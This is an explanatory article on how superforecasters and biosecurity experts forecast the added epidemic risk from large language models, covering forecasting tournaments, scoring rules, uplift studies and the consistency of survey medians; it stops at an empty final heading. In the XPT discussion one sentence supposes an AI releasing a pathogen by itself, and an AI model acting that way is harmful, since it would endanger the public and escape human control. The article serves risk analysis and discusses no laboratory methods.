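# Generalist forecasters and domain experts on how far AI raises biological risk

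## Who are the two groups of forecasters, and what are they asked to predict?

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer questions about biology and give instructions for laboratory work. Biosecurity researchers, who study how to prevent dangerous outbreaks, worry that this help could let more people make a virus and start an epidemic, by accident or on purpose. Biological attacks have been so rare that past records give little idea of how large that risk is. So since 2022 researchers have asked two groups to estimate it by answering the same questions. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and domain experts are specialists in biosecurity, virology or laboratory biology.

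AI companies already test their models for biological abilities that someone could misuse, but the scores don't measure how much more likely an epidemic has become. Someone has to estimate that using judgement, and comparing the two groups is a way to find out whose judgement to trust.

### Where superforecasters come from

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a study of 284 experts who had made about 29,000 predictions, on matters such as the risk of war between states and the growth of emerging markets. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. The test was slightly unfair because Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity and there were no public winners or losers, so they had little reason to try their hardest.

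In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that at the end of the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, into five teams of twelve. Their results did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if those people had merely been lucky. On forecasts made in the first week of a question, the superforecasters' average error was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 for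 ordinary teams.

That gap reflects both the skill for which the superforecasters were selected and the effect of working with other skilled people. Tetlock and colleagues left open how well the superforecasters would have done without the elite label. A survey that collects each person's answers separately may lose some of their advantage.

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the better forecasters scored higher on intelligence tests, enjoyed puzzles and looked for evidence against their own views. Frequent updating of forecasts was the strongest behavioural sign of accuracy. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* describes a public forecasting site with more than 100,000 users, whose top performers have a chance to qualify as professional superforecasters.

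A person can become a superforecaster without knowing any virology. Superforecasters' records come mostly from questions about politics and economics, though the tournament included some about pandemics.

### Who counts as a domain expert

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) distinguishes experts, who are identified by their credentials, from skilled forecasters, who are identified by the accuracy of their past predictions. Whether experts also forecast well has to be measured.

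The domain experts have quite different backgrounds. Biosecurity analysts study how accidents and attacks could happen and how to prevent them, and some have never worked in a laboratory. Virologists study viruses, while laboratory biologists do hands-on ("wet lab") experiments with cells and DNA, often without working with dangerous viruses. Some experts have more than one of these backgrounds.

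The mix of experts varies from survey to survey, so a result for the experts in one may not hold for those in another. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and skilled generalists, recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It found the experts among the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, at AI-biosecurity workshops and in think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. A later survey by the institute, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, grouped biosecurity experts and virologists separately. It questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and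 17 virologists.

### Uplift, and why it is only part of the risk

Uplift is how much more people can do with AI than without it, but the term is used inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute means help for bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which involves no human user. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) is stricter, reserving "real uplift" for cases where AI enables an untrained person to do a complex technical task competently.

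Studies of how AI affects biological risk usually compare novices (people with little or no laboratory experience) who have an LLM and the internet with novices who have only the internet. The type of task matters a lot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested work done on a computer and concluded that LLMs can bring people with limited training up to expert level or beyond. Handling living cells takes manual skills that these tasks don't test.

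Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not give the risk of an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out a chain of quantities to multiply together, for attacks by one person or a very small group:

- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share the authorities or other obstacles would stop
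- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attempt is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people would die if it did

Each of these is a parameter in a risk model. Laboratory uplift mainly affects the second, which is the one biologists know most about. But judging what next year's models will be able to do, and whether their safeguards will hold, takes expertise in machine learning. Estimating how many people would try takes expertise in terrorism, and estimating how many would be caught takes expertise in security.

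In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus such as influenza from about 1% to 11%, and also helps with planning an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack goes from 0.15% to about 1%, a smaller rise, about sevenfold. The 90% range around the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. The same help from AI would add no risk if nobody wanted to attempt an attack. Setting out the steps in a model also doesn't guarantee agreement. Righetti points to two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

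### Three kinds of question

For **capability milestones**, forecasters give a date by which AI will reach a stated level on a test. The main example is matching a top team of human virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Such a forecast is fairly easy to check by giving the test to both the AI and human experts and comparing their scores. A forecast of a late date can turn out wrong within months if AI reaches the milestone early.

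**Results of uplift experiments.** Forecasters can also predict an experiment's results before they are out. The important case is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that differences in outcome can be put down to the treatment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran one with 153 novices in a working laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what percentage of each group would finish three core tasks, and went back to them with the results three months later. This is about as clean a test of forecasting as the subject offers, because nobody could look up the answer. The result is still somewhat noisy, since with 77 people in the LLM group, one more success moves it by 1.3 percentage points.

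The surveys ask how likely a human-caused epidemic is in a particular year, usually 2028. "Human-caused" covers both laboratory accidents and deliberate release. The threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's first study was more than 100,000 deaths, while Parry and colleagues used at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Forecasters first give a baseline risk, which assumes no particular AI capability. They then give conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event has happened, such as AI reaching a milestone.

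These last forecasts matter most for policy, but they may never be usefully checked. Suppose one person puts the risk at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%. The first gives a 99.7% probability that 2028 will pass quietly and the second gives 98.5%, so a quiet 2028 would hardly favour either forecast. The record would favour the lower figure by three to one only after about 90 quiet years in a row, with the risk unchanged. An epidemic would be stronger evidence, but people might not agree on where it came from. Righetti, writing decades after the 1977 influenza outbreak, lists it as only potentially an accidental release. Conditional forecasts are also hard to check because, once AI has reached a milestone, nobody can observe how the same year would have gone if it had not.

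### Medians, ranges and scores

The surveys mostly report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. This is sensible for small probabilities, because one very worried respondent can raise the average a lot. If five people answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3% and the average is over 4%.

A median doesn't show how much respondents disagree, so researchers also report the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the median risk for 2028 was 0.3%, and the interquartile range ran from 0.005% to 1%. A quarter of the respondents put the risk at one in 20,000 or less, and another quarter put it at one in 100 or more. The range measures how much respondents differ from each other, not how unsure each of them is.

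For yes-or-no questions the standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. You take the probability the forecaster gave to each possible outcome, subtract 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, square the differences and add them up. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who says an event is 90% likely:

- If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

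A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. (Some papers count only one of the two terms, which halves every score.) The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. It is not much use for very rare events. If the event doesn't happen in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% would score 0.00002 and a forecast of 1.5% would score 0.00045, both nearly perfect.

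Other questions have a number as the answer, such as the percentage of novices who finish a task. Forecasters then give several cut-off points, called quantiles. A forecaster might give a 10% chance that the result will be below 3%, a 50% chance that it will be below 12%, and a 90% chance that it will be below 30%. A common scoring rule measures how far each cut-off is from the true result and penalizes a miss more heavily on the side the forecaster thought unlikely. In the example, the penalty at the top cut-off would be nine times as large for a result of 40% as for a result of 20%, although both are ten points away from it. A wide range always receives some penalty, while a narrow range receives a small one if it is in the right place and a large one if it isn't. Parry and colleagues used a rule of this general type to rank their respondents on 12 questions.

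### The case for each group

Specialists know the mechanisms involved. For example, a biologist who has trained beginners has seen which steps they fail at and can say whether written advice would have helped. Some of the evidence is also hard for outsiders to get, because public reviews of research on dangerous pathogens are meant to leave out the most sensitive details. Forecasters also need subject knowledge to use base rates, the frequencies of similar past events, because they have to decide which events count as similar. They might have to judge, for instance, whether a lone attacker with an AI system is more like earlier bioterrorists or more like people who took up some other new technology. Knowledge helped even in the geopolitical tournaments, where the more accurate forecasters knew more about politics.

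Generalists have practice turning incomplete evidence into probabilities, and they have had repeated feedback on how far off their forecasts were. The Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters to start from several reference classes (groups of comparable past events) before looking at the details of a case. Atanasov and Himmelstein sorted the known signs of forecasting skill into five families, roughly in order of strength, with past accuracy first and subject expertise last. In Tetlock's 2005 study, the experts who most disliked open questions were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own fields.

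Most parameters in the chain fall outside any one specialist's field. A virologist who estimates how many people would attempt an attack, for example, is working outside virology and usually has no forecasting record to make up for it.

The weak point in the generalists' case is that their record may not apply to forecasts of biological risk. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters soon learned the answers. Superforecasters' accuracy fell when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10%, so their finer distinctions did carry information, but that is far from showing that they can tell a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%.

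Specialists could learn to forecast to some extent. A training module of about 45 minutes improved accuracy for the rest of the tournament year. But the gain was small. Among people working alone in the second year, the average first-week error was 0.42 with training and 0.46 without it, compared with 0.25 for the superforecasters. On capability milestones, neither group has an obvious advantage, since the answer depends mostly on how fast machine learning advances, and the organisers didn't choose either group for its knowledge of that.

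## How did the two groups compare in earlier forecasting on disease and on AI?

Few studies have tested superforecasters and experts side by side, despite superforecasters' reputation for beating experts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed all the comparisons they could find. They were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that these forecasters beat simple statistical models. They found little good evidence on whether forecasters beat experts, because in some studies the experts had aims besides accuracy and other studies had too few experts to give a good combined forecast.

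### The 30% claim

The best-known claim is that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts, who could see classified information, by about 30%. It comes from a study of the IARPA tournament by Goldstein and colleagues, who compared the analysts' prediction market with many ways of combining the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade bets on an event and the price serves as its probability. The 30% is the margin for the best way of combining the forecasts, which gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1.

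In other comparisons from the same study, a prediction market among the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the forecasters' answers did notably worse than the analysts. So a good part of the 30% advantage seems to come from how the forecasts were combined.

The figure isn't a result about superforecasters either, although members of the Good Judgment team described it as one in 2017. In the comments under Leech and Yagudin's review, a reader pointed out that the winning method used thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. A Good Judgment representative confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool, and the reviewers corrected their text. Another reader doubted that the analysts were domain experts on the questions they answered, since a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have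 been forecasting the price of the rouble. The figure may therefore be very weak evidence on how superforecasters compare with domain experts.

### Forecasts about disease

The best study in Leech and Yagudin's review found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, from the think tank IFP, concludes that the top forecasters seem slightly better than domain experts but don't have the huge advantage people often claim for them. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research in the review didn't include superforecasters, and argued that the best results come from using both groups together.

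Researchers could check expert forecasts about COVID-19 against what happened. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the UK public for four predictions about the end of that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*). The table shows the median answers, with a separate column for the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

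| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate public | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

(All the outcomes except the number of deaths are themselves estimates.)

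The experts' forecasts were closer to the actual outcomes on every question. Their advantage was largest on infections and fatality rates, where it helps to know that many infections go uncounted. Their forecasts of the number of deaths were much too low and fairly close to those of the numerate public.

They were also overconfident. Each person gave ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so three out of four should have been right. The experts averaged 1.8 out of four. On UK deaths, 36% of the experts' ranges contained the outcome, compared with 16% for the numerate public and 10% for the public as a whole.

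This is decent evidence that people who know a subject forecast it better than people who don't, but the laypeople were not skilled forecasters, so it can't show how superforecasters would have done. The study also used "expert" broadly, and its sample, recruited through social media, included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers and only one virologist.

Experts misjudged the 2014 Ebola outbreak as well as COVID-19. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published Ebola forecasts in which only 37% of the predictions were within 50% of the actual number of deaths.

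The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *Can humans beat computer models* describes a contest the school ran in 2021, in which 93 people forecast UK cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Experts and non-experts both took part, but the organisers combined all their forecasts into one median to compare people with computer models, so the median doesn't show which group did better.

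### How the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked

Before the AI surveys, the fullest comparison of superforecasters and experts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It covered threats that could kill a large part or all of humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

Ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that short-run events that can stand in for the long-run ones are hard to find. A tournament cannot wait until 2100 to award prizes, so the XPT rewarded other things as well as accuracy and had the two groups argue with each other.

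Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, describes four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised again.
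4. Each merged group saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups, and its members could make final changes.

Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions, they also earned rewards for correctly predicting what other participants would say. Those predictions can be scored immediately, but this method rewards knowing what other people believe, and those beliefs may be false. Participants could also earn bonuses for persuasive written arguments. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

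There were 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's own posts reverses these numbers, but that must be a mistake, because 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey.

Only 14 of the experts were specialists in biological risk. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams lists eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors, a professor and two people in advisory or strategic jobs, some with more than one role. Six worked on health security, and the rest on technology policy, infectious disease forecasting, computational biology, synthetic biology or bioengineering. None gave virology as their area.

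The experts were probably more worried than most people in their field. The institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. About 42% of all the XPT's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute told a reader of Williams's post that it would expect people sampled at a global health security conference to be less concerned about catastrophes.

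### What the groups forecast about pathogens

The main tournament asked how likely it was that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, within five years. Participants debated this question and wrote down their reasons. The organisers feared that discussing how a pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity, or everyone, would create information hazards (knowledge that could help someone do harm). They therefore asked about these outcomes in private surveys before and after the tournament, without asking for reasons.

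All 14 biorisk experts answered the opening survey, but only seven answered the closing one, along with 73 superforecasters. The table gives the final median forecasts. Its last four rows come from the closing survey, so the expert medians there are based on seven people.

| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people, by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
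| The same, by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Non-engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people, by 2030 | 0.5% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1.69% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 3.62% | 8.14% |
| Non-engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of people, by 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of people, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Non-engineered pathogen causes extinction, by 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
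| Engineered pathogen causes extinction, by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups' forecasts were fairly close for non-engineered pathogens, except on extinction. They were furthest apart on extinction from an engineered pathogen, where the experts' median was 100 times the generalists'. There are no written reasons to explain that gap because of the precaution about information hazards.

None of these questions matches the ones in the later AI surveys. An unmodified virus that escaped from a laboratory would be "human-caused" but not "engineered". The death tolls are hundreds of times larger than the 100,000 that the later surveys used. The XPT asked for a single overall probability rather than conditional forecasts, so each participant had to guess what governments would do about the risk. Williams suggested asking in future for forecasts that assume particular policies.

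In the written explanations available, most teams first used the historical record to estimate a yearly risk of about 0.3% to 0.35% for natural pandemics. At that rate, the chance by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. Both groups gave much lower forecasts, mainly because they thought vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance had made such a disaster less likely.

Participants had hardly any record of deliberate attacks to start from, and they disagreed about whether to count failed or suspected ones. Most counted only actual uses that met the question's death toll, which usually gave a base rate of zero. Most teams expected dangerous pathogens to become easier to make, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make one lethal enough. Many doubted that states or terrorists would want a weapon they couldn't aim. Others replied that this wouldn't deter someone who wanted to kill everyone.

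The groups also forecast particular routes to disaster, and the experts did not always give the higher forecast. They expected 0.5 laboratory escapes with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 0.68. For biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths, the experts expected 3.4 and the superforecasters 2. The forecasts include fractions partly because the origin of an outbreak may stay in dispute. If a panel later puts the chance of a laboratory escape at 30%, the outbreak counts as 0.3 of an event.

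The experts' median forecast was zero attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, both for states and for other groups. The superforecasters gave 0.15 for states and 0.038 for other groups. The experts' zeros are hard to reconcile with their 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill about 80 million people by 2050. Some of that 8% could reflect accidents rather than attacks. Most of the biorisk questions were optional, so different people may have answered them, and some may have rounded a small expectation down to zero. Williams also suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route, or that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself.

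Whether speeding up science does more good than harm can depend on which group one believes. Clancy, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the XPT forecasts to weigh the benefits of faster science against the risk that it might bring engineered pandemics sooner. By Clancy's calculation, the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, the experts' figures make faster science a bad idea for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters but treats the question as open.

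### Four months of argument changed few minds

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the two groups failed to converge on good forecasts, despite hopes that they would. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. For all threats combined, the median expert ended with a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

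The two groups' forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens diverged between the opening and closing surveys. The superforecasters' median fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Dropout doesn't explain this, because the pattern is the same among those who answered both surveys.

The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, several participants described slow written exchanges with strangers. One, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and usually waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. There were also fewer experts left to argue with by the end, because 51% had dropped out, compared with 19% of the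 superforecasters.

The disagreement may also have come from general views of how fragile civilisation is, and had little to do with biology. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war as well, as they would if they applied one such view to every topic. Evidence about viruses would do little to change a view like that.

It is also unclear how literally to take the smallest probabilities. In a separate survey by the institute, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could matter for a figure like 0.01%.

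### Which group was more accurate by 2025?

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. (Clancy counts 59 questions, presumably because many asked about several dates.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the middle person in a ranking of 100 and someone seven places higher.

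Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was possibly enough to beat the no-change rule but not enough to beat the trend rule.

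Although the two groups tied overall, they differed clearly on AI. XPT participants forecast how well language models would score on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome.

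| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were more surprised in all four cases. The same general progress in language models lies behind all four results, so the table is closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones. Multiplying the ratios together would favour the experts by about 65 to one, but that calculation assumes the results are independent. Both groups later made the same kind of mistake about when AI would match virologists.

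Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions. They seem to have expected less from new technology in general, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Their overall score therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind the organisers included.

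The participants may have underestimated progress on the AI tests partly because they expected little growth in training spending and algorithmic efficiency. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates from the research group Epoch. Epoch put the growth in spending on AI training at 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' forecasts implied 6% to 11% and the experts' 6% to 20%. Epoch also estimated that better algorithms would make training 1.6 to 4.5 times as efficient each year, while the superforecasters expected 1.2 to 1.6 times and the experts 1.4 to 1.7 times.

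An earlier contest had a similar result. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on tests including MATH. Both skilled forecasters and AI experts predicted scores that were too low, but later accounts disagree about which group was further off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were. It adds that their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the experts underestimated progress more. The 2026 account is more detailed and fits the XPT results better, but the contest is weak evidence for ranking the two groups.

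AI experts can make poor forecasts about AI. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, machine learning experts told the research group AI Impacts that it would be years before AI could write a high school history essay. Still, specialist knowledge may matter more in forecasting AI than in forecasting politics. Leech and Yagudin thought there was a 40% chance that forecasting in complex fields such as machine learning would be better left to competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting.

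Accuracy on the XPT's early questions has not so far shown whose long-run forecasts to trust, though its organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk, but that skill is a much weaker reason to believe them than a record of accurately forecasting real events.

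The next set of forecasts can be checked in 2030, and some questions will separate the groups better than others. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%. Both groups predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, so that question will show little about which group understands epidemics better.

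## How much do the two groups think AI would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic?

XPT participants gave overall probabilities for deadly pathogens, so their answers don't show how much of the risk they attributed to AI. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked about that directly in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had matched a top team of virologists on the VCT by early 2026.

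### What the forecasters had to estimate

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Some of the experts were members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a network of researchers in that field. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, so they had stronger formal qualifications than the XPT's 14 biorisk specialists, more than half of whom were graduate students.

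Participants first gave their baseline risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They then gave a new forecast for 2028 under each of thirteen scenarios in which AI reached a particular result on an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026. This design suits biologists because they are told what AI can do and only have to judge what would follow. At least for this part, they don't need to know how fast machine learning is advancing.

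In a separate set of questions, the forecasters estimated how much various safeguards would change the risk if AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. The table shows the main results for the median expert.

| Assumption | Risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
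| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Some of the other scenarios raised the median about as much as the VCT did.

A baseline of 0.3% a year means about one such epidemic every 330 years, if the risk stayed constant. Whether that is high or low depends on whether the 1977 influenza outbreak counts as an accident of this size. Counting it gives one event in the roughly 80 years since the Second World War, or a little over 1% a year, but without it there may be no events to start from. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected roughly 0.19 attacks of this size by 2050, which is nearly 0.7% a year before adding any accidents, while the experts' median was zero. The later figure of 0.3% falls between these two forecasts.

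The baseline includes whatever AI progress each forecaster expected by 2028, along with some chance of surprises, so it isn't an estimate of the risk in a world without AI.

### How closely did the groups agree?

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts', but its summary gives figures only for the experts. There could still be a fairly large difference between the groups, because 22 superforecasters is a small sample when opinions vary this much.

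If the answers of 22 superforecasters are ranked from lowest to highest, a 95% confidence interval for the median of the wider population they represent runs from about the 7th answer to the 16th, nearly the whole middle half of the group. Parry and colleagues later asked an almost identical question about 2028, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If the 22 superforecasters disagreed that much, a different 22 could easily have had a median several times higher or lower. The result is therefore good evidence against a hundredfold gap between the groups, but it can't rule out a threefold one.

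Even rough agreement is a change from 2022. As Williams reported, the XPT's biorisk experts gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.8%. There are a few possible reasons why the gap shrank:

- The new question was about one year in the near future, so general views about how fragile civilisation is had less room to affect the answers.
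- It set a much lower death toll. On smaller events, such as laboratory escapes with more than 1,000 deaths, the XPT's experts had not been consistently more worried than its superforecasters.
- The experts were different people. The institute had recruited the XPT's experts partly through groups that work on existential risk, while many of the later ones came from university laboratories.

The study can't separate these explanations. The change of experts probably mattered, because the XPT had so few biorisk specialists, but the difference in the death tolls the two studies asked about seems at least as important. People can agree that an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is possible and still disagree about whether a pathogen could kill hundreds of millions.

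### Are 0.3% and 1.5% consistent?

A forecaster's baseline should be an average of the risk with the milestone and the risk without it, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each case is:

baseline = (chance of milestone × risk with it) + (chance of no milestone × risk without it)

By the law of total probability, a person's baseline risk must be at least the chance that AI reaches the milestone multiplied by the risk if it does. If someone gives a baseline of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% if AI reaches the milestone, the chance of the milestone can't be more than 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%.

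Even 20% is only possible if the forecaster thinks there would be no risk at all without the milestone. That would be a strange view, since laboratory accidents can happen without any help from AI. If the forecaster puts the risk without the milestone at 0.2%, the chance of reaching it has to be about 8%:

(0.08 × 1.5%) + (0.92 × 0.2%) ≈ 0.3%

The forecasters' views on timing fit this fairly well, because the median respondent didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But the 0.3% estimate depended on that milestone being unlikely. In April 2025 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists. A forecaster who learned this and changed no other belief should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

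TIME drew roughly that conclusion, under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had given a forecast for a situation that most of them thought was years away, and the test result came from SecureBio. Combining the two is reasonable, but the fivefold figure for today's AI is then an inference about what the experts ought to believe, not quite a prediction they made.

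There is also a problem with applying the formula to medians, because the median baseline and the median conditional forecast can come from different people. Here are three imaginary forecasters, each perfectly consistent:

| Forecaster | Baseline | Risk with milestone | Risk without it | Chance of milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 50% |
| B | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.026% | 5% |
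| C | 2% | 3% | 1% | 50% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 50% |

The medians match the ones in the study, but the median chance of the milestone is 50%, far above the 20% limit, because that limit applies to each person's forecasts and not to medians taken across people. None of the three expects a fivefold increase. A raises the forecast by a third, C raises it by half, and B multiplies it by 15. Finding how much a typical expert thought AI would matter requires calculating each person's ratio first and then taking the median of those ratios.

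### What does the rise to 1.5% measure?

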